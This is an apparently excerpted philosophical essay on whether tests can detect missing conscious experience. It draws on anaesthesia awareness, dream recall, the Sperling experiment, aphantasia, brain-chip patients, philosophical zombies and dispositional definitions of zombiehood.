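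What the patients experience is also uncertain. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that patients do not use the free hand to alert the staff, although one would expect this from someone who woke up during an operation. They might be conscious but calm, or confused, or unable to begin an action without being told to. They might also be processing speech without experiencing it. So the forearm studies give good evidence that people can understand a command and later have no memory of it, and somewhat weaker evidence that they consciously experienced it.

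There is separate evidence that drugs can affect memory without affecting wakefulness to the same degree. Etomidate, another anaesthetic, normally sedates mice and impairs their memory. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review of research on anaesthetics, describes mice that lack one component of a receptor the drug acts on. Etomidate sedated them about as much as it sedated other mice but did not impair their memory. A patient who remembers nothing may therefore have been unconscious, or may have received a drug that prevented memories from forming.

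In the 1960s, the doctor Bernard Levinson tried to recover such memories through hypnosis. During surgery, the anaesthetist pretended that the patient was turning blue. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on the subject, reports that under hypnosis a month later, four of Levinson's ten patients repeated the anaesthetist's words almost exactly, and four more vaguely remembered someone talking. Hypnosis is an unreliable way to recover memories, so the result is hard to trust. Even if the patients' brains did record the words, the patients may not have experienced hearing them.

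People can also have experiences that are unrelated to their surroundings. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* describes interviews with volunteers who had been given various anaesthetics and had stopped responding for a period. Of those given dexmedetomidine, 15 out of 18 described dreams or similar experiences. None had noticed anything in the room. If an examiner had asked these volunteers about the smell of coffee while they were unresponsive, they would not have answered and might well not have experienced the smell, but they would have been conscious.

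### Forgotten dreams

Healthy sleepers forget most of what they dream, and researchers can reduce the forgetting by waking them often. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, sounded an alarm every 15 to 30 minutes while seven people slept in a laboratory. Each time, they asked what had last been going through the person's mind. The researchers allowed three kinds of answer, because a sleeper might know they had been experiencing something but be unable to say what.

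The researchers asked this question 741 times. In 45 per cent of cases the person described an experience, and in 22 per cent they said there had been none. In the remaining 33 per cent they said they had been experiencing something but could not remember what. If the researchers had counted only descriptions, they would have grouped these cases with those in which the person reported no experience.

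The size of this middle group varies a lot between studies. In *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis*, a study of 20 people, sleepers gave such answers after about 16 per cent of awakenings from a common stage of light sleep and only 2 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. How researchers phrase the question and how long the sleeper takes to wake up probably both matter. Some people who say they have forgotten a dream may not have had one, and waking up may just have given them the feeling of having dreamt.

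Reports of having experienced nothing during sleep are no easier to interpret. Some sleepers may have forgotten that they dreamed at all. The problem is especially clear with sleepwalking and similar episodes, where people get up or look around while partly asleep. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* reports that patients recalled no experience after 19 per cent of such episodes, even though they had sometimes opened their eyes and looked around in apparent surprise. They may have acted without experience, or they may have forgotten it within seconds. Asking sooner leaves less time to forget, but people cannot be interviewed until they are awake.

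### Can people experience more than they can report?

As far as anyone knows, the patients and sleepers described so far could have reported their experience if they had been able to move or remember. Block makes the more controversial claim that even healthy, attentive people experience more than they can report. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling.

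In 1960 Sperling showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. Most could name only about four, although they said they had seen more. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to indicate which row to name. People could name about three of the four letters in that row. They did not know in advance which row it would be, so they must still have had information about roughly nine of the twelve letters when they heard the tone. If Sperling waited a second before playing the tone, they did no better than without it.

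Block believes the participants. He thinks they experienced all or almost all of the letters as specific shapes, but working memory, which holds information for immediate use, has room for only about four. They could have reported any one of the letters, but not all of them. Block says experience "overflows" what people can report. This would also explain why a scene seems richer than any description people could give of it a moment later.

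His critics accept that the information was there but deny that people experienced all of it. The brain may have stored most of the letters unconsciously until the tone drew attention to one row. On this view, people saw a few letters clearly and had only a general impression of the others. Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues tested this in 2009 by sometimes replacing letters with shapes that only looked like letters, in rows participants did not have to name. The participants often failed to notice and still believed they had seen only letters. Their feeling of having seen every letter is therefore weak evidence that they experienced each one in detail. Block can reply that they may have experienced the odd shapes without recognizing them as odd, since recognizing something takes more than seeing it.

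Ian Phillips (2011) objected instead that the tone, which comes just after the letters, could affect how people experience them, because the brain takes time to produce an experience and uses information that arrives slightly later. People might experience in detail only the row that the tone indicates. If so, the experiment would not show that they experienced the other rows in detail.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett (2011) doubted that any experiment could support the claim that people have experiences they cannot access at all. They imagined a surgeon who isolates the brain area that processes colour, so that it works normally but sends nothing to the rest of the brain. The patient looks at a red apple and says that it has no colour. A theorist who locates the experience of colour in that area would have to say that the patient is experiencing red without knowing it. Cohen and Dennett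 found this absurd and thought that no observation could show whether the theorist was right.

This is a good objection to experience that is completely cut off from the rest of the mind. It is less effective against Block's interpretation of Sperling, in which people can report each letter if the tone directs them to it. Both sides can explain the main result, and the choice between them depends largely on how much one trusts people's impression that they saw every letter. The dispute matters little for the patients who responded under anaesthesia, since Block's critics can agree that someone understood a command, experienced it and then forgot it. Even if Block is right, that wouldn't show that a patient could smell strong coffee for several minutes, concentrate on it and sincerely deny smelling anything, because Sperling's participants failed to report only details that were shown for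 a fraction of a second.

### Lacking one kind of experience

Sometimes a missing report probably means missing experience. On the usual view, blindsight patients have no visual experience of the lines and lights whose position they can guess. Phillips argued in 2021 that their vision is instead very poor but conscious, and that they say "I saw nothing" because they hesitate to call such a faint impression seeing. Some patients say they feel that something moved. But even if they have no visual experience in the blind area, they hear the experimenter's questions, may get bored, and usually see normally in the rest of their visual field.

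People who lack mental imagery are another example. In 2010 Adam Zeman and colleagues described MX, a retired building surveyor who could no longer picture friends and places in his mind after a heart procedure. He could still describe landmarks accurately and answer questions that most people answer by forming a picture. In 2015 Zeman and colleagues named the condition aphantasia. Many people have had it since birth, and some discover as adults that others mean it literally when they talk about picturing something.

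Pupil measurements also support what people with aphantasia report. When most people imagine a bright shape, their pupils shrink slightly, as they would if they were looking at one. Lachlan Kay and colleagues found in 2022 that this did not happen in people with aphantasia, although their pupils responded normally to real bright shapes. This result makes it more likely that they form weaker images or none, rather than forming images unconsciously, as a few researchers suggest.

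MX's case closely resembles what Schneider hopes to find with a chip. He lost one kind of experience, noticed it, and could still do most of the tasks that seem to require it, but he did some of them differently. Most people take longer to recognize an object the further it has been rotated, as if they were turning it in their mind. MX did not. His brain activity also differed from other people's when he tried to picture a face. So his case does not show that an experience can disappear while everything else in the mind stays the same.

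MX lacked visual images, but nobody would call him a zombie, because he still saw the people he was talking to. The same goes for someone who cannot smell after an illness or has never been able to feel pain. A zombie has no experience at all, so anyone who concluded that a person was a zombie because they couldn't smell would also have to show, with separate evidence for each, that the person doesn't see, hear, feel thirst or worry.

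The conclusion is still premature if the person stops reporting anything at all. Someone who gives no answer about smells, sounds or pain behaves like the woman Owen scanned. A long list of missing reports may have a single cause, such as paralysis, and in that case an examiner who treats each one as a separate failure is counting the same fault many times.

Calling a blindsight patient a zombie is misleading, even if the claim is limited to vision. Someone who was a zombie only with respect to vision would walk around and describe paintings like anyone else, but a blindsight patient bumps into things on the blind side, does not reach for a glass there without prompting, and tells the doctor that they cannot see it.

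### Blind people who say that they can see

People can also claim too much in their reports. In one of his letters, the Roman philosopher Seneca describes Harpaste, a woman in his household who suddenly went blind. She did not know it, and kept asking her attendant to take her somewhere else because the house was dark. Doctors now use the name Anton's syndrome for denial of blindness after brain damage, usually to the visual cortex on both sides. A patient may confidently misdescribe the doctor's clothes, or walk into a door and blame the lighting.

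One explanation is that the damage prevents other parts of the brain from detecting that the visual cortex has stopped working. Those parts then fill the gap with guesses, which the patient believes. Another is that the patient mistakes vivid mental images for sight. In 1995 Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a blind patient who could form visual images and seemed to mistake them for sight. For example, she said she saw things she had only touched or heard.

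If that is right, some of these patients are wrong about their eyesight but not about having visual experience. The syndrome is clear evidence that people can sincerely claim to see when they cannot, and weaker evidence that they can be wrong about whether they are having an experience at all. The patients' mistake also differs from the one Chalmers's Joe would have to make, because their behaviour shows that something is wrong, for example when they miscount the fingers a doctor holds up.

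Schneider and Mandik mention this kind of denial when they discuss brain chips. A faulty chip could lead to it if the surgeons had also damaged the areas that normally detect a loss of sight.

### What a faulty chip could do

The chip patient who does not mention the coffee could have any of these problems, and a faulty chip could cause most of them while leaving the patient's sense of smell intact. The likely problems depend partly on which part of the brain the surgeons replaced. For example, a faulty chip in a language area is more likely to affect the patient's words than their sense of smell.

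| Effect of the chip | What the patient does | What the examiner could try |
|---|---|---|
| It weakens the signals that normally draw attention to a smell | Talks about something else | Ask the patient to sniff and concentrate |
| It disrupts the formation of memories | Says a minute later that there was no smell | Ask while the cup is still there |
| It disrupts language | Gives a wrong word or none | Ask the patient to match two cups that smell the same |
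| It blocks speech and movement | Does not respond | Look for brain signals when the patient imagines tennis |
| It stops information about smells from reaching the areas that form judgments | Answers "nothing" and means it | Ask the patient to guess which cup contains coffee |

The brain tests would be harder to use on this patient than on people with injuries. A functional MRI scanner detects changes in blood flow, and a chip has no blood supply. EEG detects electrical currents from large groups of neurons. If the surgeons had replaced the area that becomes active when people imagine playing tennis, the patient might imagine playing without producing a signal that either machine could detect. Engineers could monitor the chip's own activity instead, but they would need to know which activity corresponded to imagining tennis, and the patient could not report when that was happening.

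Schneider's procedure gives the surgeons one advantage over doctors who treat injuries, because they can switch off the chip and let the original tissue work again. If the patient then says, "I could smell it the whole time, but I couldn't get the word out," that would be good evidence of a fault in language or movement. If the patient remembers no smell, the surgeons learn less, since the chip may have removed the experience or only the memory of it. They could repeat the test and ask the patient to squeeze a hand as soon as they smell anything, much as anaesthetists do with the isolated forearm technique.

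The last fault in the table is the most difficult. The patient concentrates, speaks normally, answers at once, and reports no smell. If they can still guess which cup contains coffee, the case resembles blindsight, because information about smells is reaching some parts of the brain. On Block's view, the tissue that supports the experience might still be active, and the patient might be smelling coffee without being able to judge that they are. Cohen and Dennett would say that nothing could count as evidence for such an experience. In practice, the surgeons would have good reason to believe the patient and stop the operation. The patient can still hear their questions and see the cup, but has probably lost the sense of smell.

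## Could a philosophical zombie fail the test?

A philosophical zombie could fail a test for experience, but only if its conscious twin would fail the same test. Suppose a virus has destroyed a man's sense of smell. When an examiner holds a cup of coffee under his nose, he says, "Nothing." His zombie twin has the same damaged nerves, so the same neurons fire and it says "Nothing" too. Without the virus, both would have said "Coffee" and passed.

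The examiner has learned something about this person's nose, attention or speech. But the answer gives no reason to think the person is the zombie rather than the man, because either would have given the same answer. Brain tests have the same problem. Some healthy volunteers fail scanner tests of whether they can follow instructions, and their zombie twins would fail too.

Even if a zombie said that it had no experience, this would not show that it was a zombie, because its conscious twin would say the same thing and be wrong. Conscious people can hold beliefs almost as strange. For example, some people with Cotard's delusion insist that they are dead.

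In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) consider a stricter version of the Turing test. A machine passes the usual test if its answers are as good as a person's. Their "Brainy-Turing-Test" also requires the nervous system to be doing the right things. A zombie would still pass, because its brain does everything its conscious twin's does. The test may also reject beings that it should accept. Artificial hearts and kidneys can work, so an artificial brain might support experience, but it would fail because it isn't made of neurons.

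Flanagan and Polger note that some philosophers will deny that a zombie could pass, because they think an experience is identical to a brain state. On that view, two people in exactly the same brain state must have the same experience, so there are no zombies. But if zombies are possible, examiners cannot tell them from conscious people.

### What this means for the chip patient

A patient with chips in their brain could be at most a functional zombie, but much the same argument applies. An examiner who opened the patient's skull would find the chips but still not know whether they supported any experience.

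If the chips do exactly what the neurons did, a patient who no longer experiences smells will still say "Coffee", so the test cannot detect the loss. A patient who does fail, perhaps because of a virus the year before, would also have failed with their original neurons. Harnad (1995) similarly wrote that a robot that works just as we do might or might not be a zombie, and that we will never be able to know.

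Suppose the patient could identify coffee by smell before the operation but afterwards says "Nothing" when asked what they smell, although nothing else has changed. The chips may have affected the experience of smell or only the patient's ability to report it, but in either case the patient is no longer a functional copy of their earlier self. The failure is therefore evidence against the suspicion that the operation has produced a perfect imitation of that person, but one without experience.

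### A scanner for experience

These tests are all indirect because they examine behavior or brain activity. In *Twilight of the Zombies*, Lloyd imagines a scanner called PHEELIE that detects qualia themselves. The narrator, a philosopher who has long believed that qualia are just patterns of neural activity, gets a prototype and spends weeks scanning his family and friends. He is delighted to find qualia in the brain areas where he expected them.

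Then he pinches his own forearm and scans himself. The image shows the outline of his brain and, at other settings, all the normal activity, but no qualia. The technicians find nothing wrong with the scanner, which still detects qualia in other people. He concludes that he is a philosophical zombie.

He is devastated, or at least he sobs and wrings his hands as a devastated person would. He decides that he has been misleading people all his life by using words like "pain" for something that isn't pain, so he makes a sign with an asterisk on it and holds it up whenever he applies a mental word to himself. In a café he sees a woman with the same sign, and she introduces him to Zombies Anonymous. The members persuade the manufacturer to build a long-range scanner, which examines everyone who reads the article and finds 12,317 zombies and one human.

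An ordinary scanner could not tell a philosophical zombie from a conscious person. If the narrator's brain is physically identical to a conscious twin's, both heads give off the same heat and magnetic fields, so the scanner should produce the same image for both. To tell them apart, it would have to respond directly to experience, even though the experience did not affect any neuron. If experience does affect neurons, the narrator is not physically identical to a conscious person, so he is not a philosophical zombie.

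Another problem is how the manufacturer could have checked that the scanner worked. Chalmers (1998) argues in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* that nobody can build a "consciousness meter", because nobody can observe another person's experience directly. Researchers looking for the brain processes behind experience have to start from an assumption, usually that people who say they see red are experiencing red. Monkeys cannot talk, so researchers assume that a monkey is conscious of a light if it can use the information to press the right bar.

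In Chalmers's account, researchers first assume that people are conscious of information when it is directly available to guide speech and other behaviour. They then find by experiment that information is available in this way when a certain process, N, occurs in the brain, and conclude that consciousness occurs with N. The experiments support only the link between N and availability, so the conclusion gives little guidance when one occurs without the other. At the time, some researchers had linked consciousness to brain activity that rises and falls about 40 times a second. Chalmers remarks that the same rhythm in a test tube would almost certainly not produce experience.

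### Should the narrator believe it?

The manufacturer presumably tested PHEELIE by pinching people who then said that it hurt. The narrator also says that it hurts, so by the same standard he is in pain and the scanner has failed to detect it. He might be the first zombie it has scanned, or he might be a conscious person with an unusual brain that it cannot read, and the earlier tests don't show which. The reader survey should make him more suspicious of the scanner, because one that contradicts 12,317 people out of 12,318 is probably broken.

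He also seems to have a better reason to trust himself, because he can feel the pinch. Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* that we have direct access to our experience and don't have to infer it. McDermott (2013), in *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies*, objects that a zombie could use the same argument and be just as sure of it. He quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who accepted that you know you are not a zombie but found it hard to see how you know. When you look at a cup, you are aware of its shape and colour. Dretske thought that nothing you are aware of shows that you are aware of it, and a zombie's brain registers the same shape and colour.

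McDermott's objection shows that the narrator cannot convince anyone else by insisting that he feels the pinch, because a zombie would insist too. But someone who really feels a pinch may still have good reason to believe that they feel it. Dreamers are often sure that they are awake, but few people conclude from this that they can never tell when they are awake. So a real person whom PHEELIE classified as a zombie should still believe that they feel the pain in their arm. Their friends cannot feel that pain, but the way the manufacturer tested the scanner gives them good reason to trust the person over the scanner.

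In the story, however, the narrator really is a zombie. If he trusts himself, he will go on saying that the pinch hurts, and nothing that happens in his arm or brain will lead him to say otherwise. Whether he is wrong to say it depends on what he means.

### Zombish

Lloyd calls the narrator's language Zombish. It sounds exactly like English, but its mental words refer to different things. The English word "pain" refers to a feeling, while the Zombish word refers to whatever state makes a zombie wince and complain, which Lloyd writes as "pain*". The narrator has pain*, so he may be telling the truth when he says "I'm in pain" in Zombish. Words for emotions, colours, sounds and smells need asterisks too, and possibly the whole language does. Lloyd then asks whether anyone could add all the asterisks without contradicting themselves.

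If someone could, then zombies are logically possible, but without the imaginary scanner nobody can tell whether they themselves speak English or Zombish. A psychologist might write that pain gets worse when people pay attention to it. A human would read this as a claim about pain and a zombie as a claim about pain*, and the same experiments would support both claims. Humans and zombies could work together on a theory of consciousness for years, agree on every sentence, and never discover that they were talking about different things.

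There could also be many kinds of zombie, one for each consistent way of placing the asterisks. Lloyd mentions colour zombies, which lack only the experience of colour. No test can detect a colour zombie, because it responds to colours just as people with normal colour vision do, unlike a colour-blind person, whom a simple test can identify.

Alternatively, the asterisks might lead to a contradiction. Lloyd borrows an example from Larry Hauser, in which a zombie discovers a new chemical element, Zombesium. Discovering something seems to require noticing it, and a zombie notices nothing. But it would be perverse to say that he did not discover it, since nobody else did. If we can neither reserve words like "discover" for humans nor apply them to zombies too, the description of a zombie makes no sense, and there cannot be any zombies.

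The example does not settle the matter, because "discover" might just mean being the first to find something and tell others about it, which a zombie could do. Lloyd does not need to settle it, because he wants to show that materialists, who think the mind is wholly physical, can ignore zombies either way. If zombies are possible, they fit materialist theories as well as humans do, and if they are impossible, they pose no threat to those theories. By the same reasoning, a failed test cannot reveal a zombie, because zombies fail exactly when people do if Zombish makes sense, and there are no zombies if it doesn't.

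Lloyd also thinks it would be chauvinistic to treat the scanner's result as final. If an extraterrestrial had no qualia that the scanner could detect, but talked as sensibly as any human about pain and the colour red, Lloyd would accept that it had a mind, though perhaps one very different from ours. This is a good reason to doubt the scanner, but a weaker reason to treat pain* as another kind of experience. Someone who asks whether the extraterrestrial suffers wants to know whether anything hurts, and talking coherently about pain does not guarantee that.

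Lloyd's narrator has spoken Zombish all his life, but the chip patient learned the word "pain" when their brain was made of neurons. Suppose the chips have removed a headache without changing anything the patient says. If "It still hurts" means what it meant the week before, it is false. McDermott quotes David Papineau's description of silicon beings who function as humans do, and whose words refer to their own "schmonscious" states. These beings could point out that humans lack such states because they have no silicon. After fifty years with chips, a patient might speak as these beings do, and "It hurts" might be true again in its new sense. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, the meaning would change, and the examiner would hear the same sentence throughout.

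McDermott goes further than Lloyd and argues that the idea of a zombie, once fully worked out, is just the idea of a person. He imagines a visitor telling a zombie that it experiences nothing. The zombie asks whether colours would be more vivid if it were human, or whether Brahms would sound more beautiful. The visitor has to say no, because everything would seem to the zombie exactly as it does now. For anything the visitor claims is missing, the zombie has a state with the same causes and effects.

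McDermott compares this to people who believe that banknotes have a worth beyond the value people place on them. They imagine a world where banknotes lack this worth but everyone saves, spends and steals them as before. He thinks they have imagined the ordinary world. The comparison is less convincing for pain. Most of us can accept that money is valuable only because people treat it that way, but it is much harder to accept that a headache is only the way someone reacts to it.

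### Why would a zombie claim to have experience?

A strict zombie behaves exactly as its conscious twin does, so it also claims to have experience. It remains puzzling why either brain would produce that claim without any help from experience. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) points out that talking about consciousness is behaviour. If physical processes can explain all human behaviour, they can explain this talk too, including why people say that consciousness is hard to explain.

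In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to work out what such an explanation might look like. He imagines beings with human abilities but no experience, and does not assume that they claim to have any. Like humans, they can report only some of what goes on in their heads. For example, many people who read "Paris in the the springtime" report only one "the", because their brains have corrected the sentence before they can describe it.

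Imagine that someone shows one of these beings a picture of a rose and asks how it knows the rose is red. It cannot describe the cells in its eyes, because it may never have heard of them. It also won't say that its mouth just moved, because it can tell speaking from a muscle spasm. It will probably say that it received visual information and could tell from this that the rose was red.

The information must be very detailed, because the being can draw the petals and the bend of the stem. Alexander therefore thinks it must be arranged something like a picture. But the colours cannot come as a table of numbers, because people recognize a rose at once, and nobody can look at a page of colour codes for a tenth of a second and say what it depicts. So each point in the picture must seem to the being to have a colour that it grasps immediately and cannot break down. If the being said this aloud,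 it would sound very much like a person describing the redness of red. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 386* later acknowledged that Chalmers had made a very similar argument in *The Conscious Mind*.

The argument helps explain why a being without experience might talk about simple, indescribable colours. It does less to explain why the being would say there is something it is like to see them. Alexander calls the information an "intuitive sense" of the right colour, a phrase that already suggests experience. He admits the argument confuses him.

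Moody (1994), in *Conversations with Zombies*, doubts that zombies could have come up with talk about consciousness by themselves. He accepts that a zombie raised among humans might learn to talk about it fluently. But he imagines a planet where only zombies have ever lived. They might wake up with false memories and call this dreaming, but they would not understand why human philosophers argue about whether dreams are experiences. They would also be puzzled by the *Terminator* scenes that show the robot's view, with numbers along the bottom of the screen. Moody thinks these gaps would be a "mark of zombiehood", visible in a whole culture though not in any one member.

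Flanagan and Polger reply that zombies could develop the same words for other reasons. For example, zombies who keep bumping into trees might start to shout "Watch out!" and eventually use "seeing" to mean having one's eyes pointed the right way. If the speech centres in their brains stayed active at night while their bodies recharged, they might report the resulting stories in the morning and call them dreams. Their philosophers could then wonder whether dreams really happen during sleep, and even whether some of their neighbours might be "zombies". Flanagan and Polger concede that zombies are extremely unlikely to develop the same vocabulary as humans, but they don't think it impossible. Selmer Bringsjord also answered Moody. According to *zombies on the web*, his view is that one can't really tell zombies from humans.

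Moody's planet does not provide a test for strict zombies, because a complete physical copy of the Earth without experience would contain all the same books about dreams and science fiction films. His zombies differ from us physically and culturally because they have their own history. His argument is still relevant to the silicon-based aliens that Schneider and Mandik hoped might settle whether silicon can support experience. If such aliens had invented their own words for what experiences are like, Moody would treat this as strong evidence that they were conscious. Flanagan and Polger's story makes it weaker evidence, but still useful, since they think zombies would be very unlikely to invent such words. This test wouldn't help with a chip patient, who learned to talk about experience from conscious people.

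### A lucky match

If physical processes alone explain why people say they are conscious, it seems remarkably lucky that they are right. Alexander calls this a "baffling coincidence", and his argument does not remove it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose view he summarizes, thinks it extremely unlikely that beings would talk at length about their qualia without having any. On that view, someone who knew every physical fact about humans could infer from what humans say that they are almost certainly conscious.

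Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, quotes Chalmers as saying that the truth of our belief in consciousness then "seems somewhat miraculous". Pautz does not think the puzzle arises just because the same processes could have occurred without experience. Suppose pain is a particular biological state of the brain, and silicon creatures have a different state that plays the same role and makes them say "I'm in pain". Strictly, they would not be in pain, but on this view their state would be no worse than ours in any way that matters, and it would be no miracle that humans have the biological state instead of the silicon one.

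According to Pautz, the puzzle arises for people who accept three claims: experiences are distinct from physical states and from what those states do; experiences by their nature give people reasons, as a pain gives someone a reason to want it to stop; and only physical causes have physical effects. If all three are true, the laws of nature could have linked brain states to experiences in almost any way. Every brain state might have come with the same faint warmth, like that of a lukewarm pool, and people would still have described sunsets and complained of toothache. Oranges might have tasted like rotten flesh while everyone went on eating them and calling them delicious.

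In the actual world, people's experiences presumably fit what they say and do, but someone who accepts all three claims has trouble explaining why. Identity theorists avoid the puzzle by saying that an experience is a brain state, so there aren't two separate things to match. Interactionists avoid it by saying that experience affects the brain, so people praise oranges because of how they taste. *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (Brownstein, 2025) presents a speculative version of interactionism involving quantum mechanics, and claims that zombies would need specially arranged starting conditions to talk as we do.

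Even if interactionism is true and experience affects the brain, a philosophical zombie could not fail the test. An exact physical copy of someone that lacked experience would soon start to behave differently, unless something else moved its neurons in the same way. It might say "Nothing" when its twin said "Coffee". But it would then no longer be physically identical to its twin, and so no longer a philosophical zombie. Schneider and Mandik rely on a similar idea when they suppose that a chip without experience would send abnormal signals. If they are right, the test can detect missing experience because nobody who takes it is a philosophical zombie.

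Studying what people say about consciousness is a hard way to establish which of these views is right. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions explains what people say in its own way, and that we can't decide between the explanations without already assuming a position. The coincidence is still a reason to think that zombies are unlikely or don't exist. That would lower the probability we give to someone being a zombie before they take a test, but it would not make failing the test stronger evidence that they are one.

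### What repeated failures can show

Failures can be evidence for a different hypothesis, that a person always fails because they have no experience. Suppose this is true of 100 people in a group of 10,000, and that each of the other 9,900, who are conscious, has a 10 per cent chance of failing each test, regardless of earlier results. All 100 people without experience would fail the first test, along with about 990 conscious people, so someone who fails once has about a 9 per cent probability of having no experience. Only about 10 conscious people would fail three tests in a row, so for someone who does, the probability rises to about 91 per cent.

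After n failures in a row, the probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ). It rises so quickly because the formula treats each failure as independent evidence, which is a mistake if some conscious people have a lasting problem that stops them from reporting what they experience.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of the conscious people have a reporting defect of this kind and always fail, while the rest still fail 10 per cent of the time. The group then contains 100 people without experience, 198 conscious people with the defect, and 9,702 other conscious people. After three tests, all 198 people with the defect and about 10 of the other conscious people will have failed every time. The probability that someone who has failed three times has no experience is now only about 32.5 per cent. Further tests will eventually rule out the remaining people without the defect, but they can't distinguish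 the 100 from the 198 because both groups always fail, so the probability never goes above 34 per cent.

| Failures in a row | Probability of no experience if conscious people fail only by chance | Probability of no experience if 2 per cent of conscious people always fail | Probability of being a philosophical zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 7.9% | 1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 25.3% | 1% |
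| 3 | 91.0% | 32.5% | 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 33.6% | 1% |

The examiner would learn more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one. Suppose people with the reporting defect cannot name a smell but can usually squeeze a hand when they notice one. If 90 per cent of all conscious people pass this new test, and people without experience always fail it, then someone who fails it after failing the original test three times has about an 83 per cent chance of lacking experience. A single pass on either test would rule out the hypothesis, under which people without experience always fail.

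But someone who always fails because they have no experience is not a philosophical zombie. They behave differently from a healthy conscious person, and are more like a patient in a deep coma. Suppose instead that the 100 people without experience are strict zombies, meaning exact physical duplicates of conscious people, and that 2 per cent of them duplicate people with the reporting defect. Two zombies will always fail, and the other 98 will each fail 10 per cent of the time. After three failures, about 2.1 zombies and 208 conscious people remain on average. The probability that someone who has failed three times is a zombie is therefore still 1 per cent, as it would be after a thousand failures.

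Failing the test could change the probability that someone is a zombie only if zombies were more common among the duplicates of people who fail. Someone might suspect that people with the reporting defect are more likely than others to be zombies, but they would need a reason other than test results, because conscious people with the same defect give the same answers.

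## Is being a zombie a matter of dispositions?

A philosophical zombie has no experience, but neither does a person in dreamless sleep. Nobody calls the sleeper a zombie, presumably because they would have experiences again if woken. This suggests that a zombie lacks the disposition, or standing tendency, to have experiences, and not just experience at a given moment. The difference matters for tests because people can have a tendency without showing it every time.

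Nobody seems to have published a theory that defines zombies by their dispositions. Lloyd mentions a "zombie tendency" to talk and even philosophize as humans do, but people share that tendency, so it cannot distinguish zombies from them. In *Zombies from Below*, Robb (2008) discusses an "exact dispositional zombie", which has every disposition that a conscious person has. That is almost the opposite of a being that is a zombie because it lacks a disposition. The definitions compared here are therefore new, and no philosopher is on record as defending the two that mention dispositions.

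### Four definitions and five cases

1. The momentary definition: a zombie is anyone who has no experience now.
2. The lifetime definition: a zombie is anyone who never has any experience.
3. The experiential definition: a zombie is anyone who lacks the disposition to have experience under suitable conditions.
4. The reporting definition: a zombie is anyone who lacks the disposition to judge and report that they have experience.

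None of these definitions requires a zombie to be physically identical to a conscious person. Adding that requirement would define a philosophical zombie in the strict sense, but without it the definitions also apply to patients with injuries or chips.

The momentary definition makes almost everyone a zombie for part of the night. The lifetime definition avoids this, but it makes too much depend on a person's history. A baby whom doctors sedated at birth and who died without waking would be a zombie, even though a smaller dose would have let it feel its mother's hand. Schneider's customers, who might lose all experience when chips replace their brains, would not be zombies, because they had experiences as children. The experiential definition gives more sensible answers, since the baby had the disposition to have experiences and the customers have lost it.

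The reporting definition has trouble with a patient who wakes up paralysed during surgery. If it requires speech or some other signal, the patient counts as a zombie until the muscle relaxant wears off, which is absurd. The definition is plausible only if a silent judgment, such as "I can feel this", is enough. Even then, it seems to classify newborn babies and mice as zombies, since they probably feel pain but lack the concept of experience needed to judge that they do. A defender could require only a tendency to notice pain and react to it, but a simple machine could more easily meet that weaker requirement.

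Adults may not always be disposed to make the right judgments either. In *Phenomenal Dispositions*, Schiller argues that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge that it is true. If that can happen with a belief about one's own experience, a person might be in pain, believe that they are in pain, and still lack the disposition that the reporting definition requires.

A perfect mimic is a machine that behaves exactly like a person but cannot have any experience. It is the most zombie-like of these beings, yet under the reporting definition it is not a zombie, because it is as ready as anyone to claim that it is conscious. Those who think introspection cannot go wrong would reply that the mimic only seems to judge that it is conscious. In that case the reporting definition is no longer an alternative to the experiential one, because nobody could be disposed to make that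 judgment without being disposed to have experience.

The last case is a patient with chips in half of their brain. Suppose the chips in the visual cortex send all the right signals but support no experience, while the patient still hears normally. This patient is not a zombie under any of the definitions, because they still experience sounds. But they have lost the disposition to have visual experiences and kept the one to say that they see. The two dispositional definitions, applied to sight alone, therefore give different results for the patient the chip test was meant to identify.

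| Case | No experience now | No experience ever | No disposition to have experience | No disposition to judge and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleeper | Zombie until they wake or dream | Not a zombie | Not a zombie | Not a zombie |
| Patient who is awake but paralysed | Not a zombie | Not a zombie | Not a zombie | Not a zombie, if silent judgment is enough |
| Person who smells coffee but sometimes fails to report it | Not a zombie | Not a zombie | Not a zombie | Not a zombie |
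| Perfect mimic | Zombie | Zombie | Zombie | Not a zombie |
| Half-replaced patient who hears but does not see | Not a zombie | Not a zombie | Not a zombie, except for sight | Not a zombie |

### Why one failure does not refute a disposition

Whether the person who sometimes fails to report a smell has the disposition to report it depends on what a disposition is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest account, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, is the simple conditional analysis:

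An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

Salt is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. By the same reasoning, a patient is disposed to say "coffee" if and only if they would say it when an examiner held out a cup and asked about the smell. If the examiner does this even once and the patient says nothing, then by this analysis the patient did not have the disposition at that moment.

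Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) described cases in which this gives the wrong answer. A glass wrapped in thick packing material would not break if someone hit it, but it is still fragile. Johnston called this interference a mask. Bird's example, which *Teleological Dispositions* retells, is a poison taken with its antidote. The person survives, but the poison is still disposed to kill.

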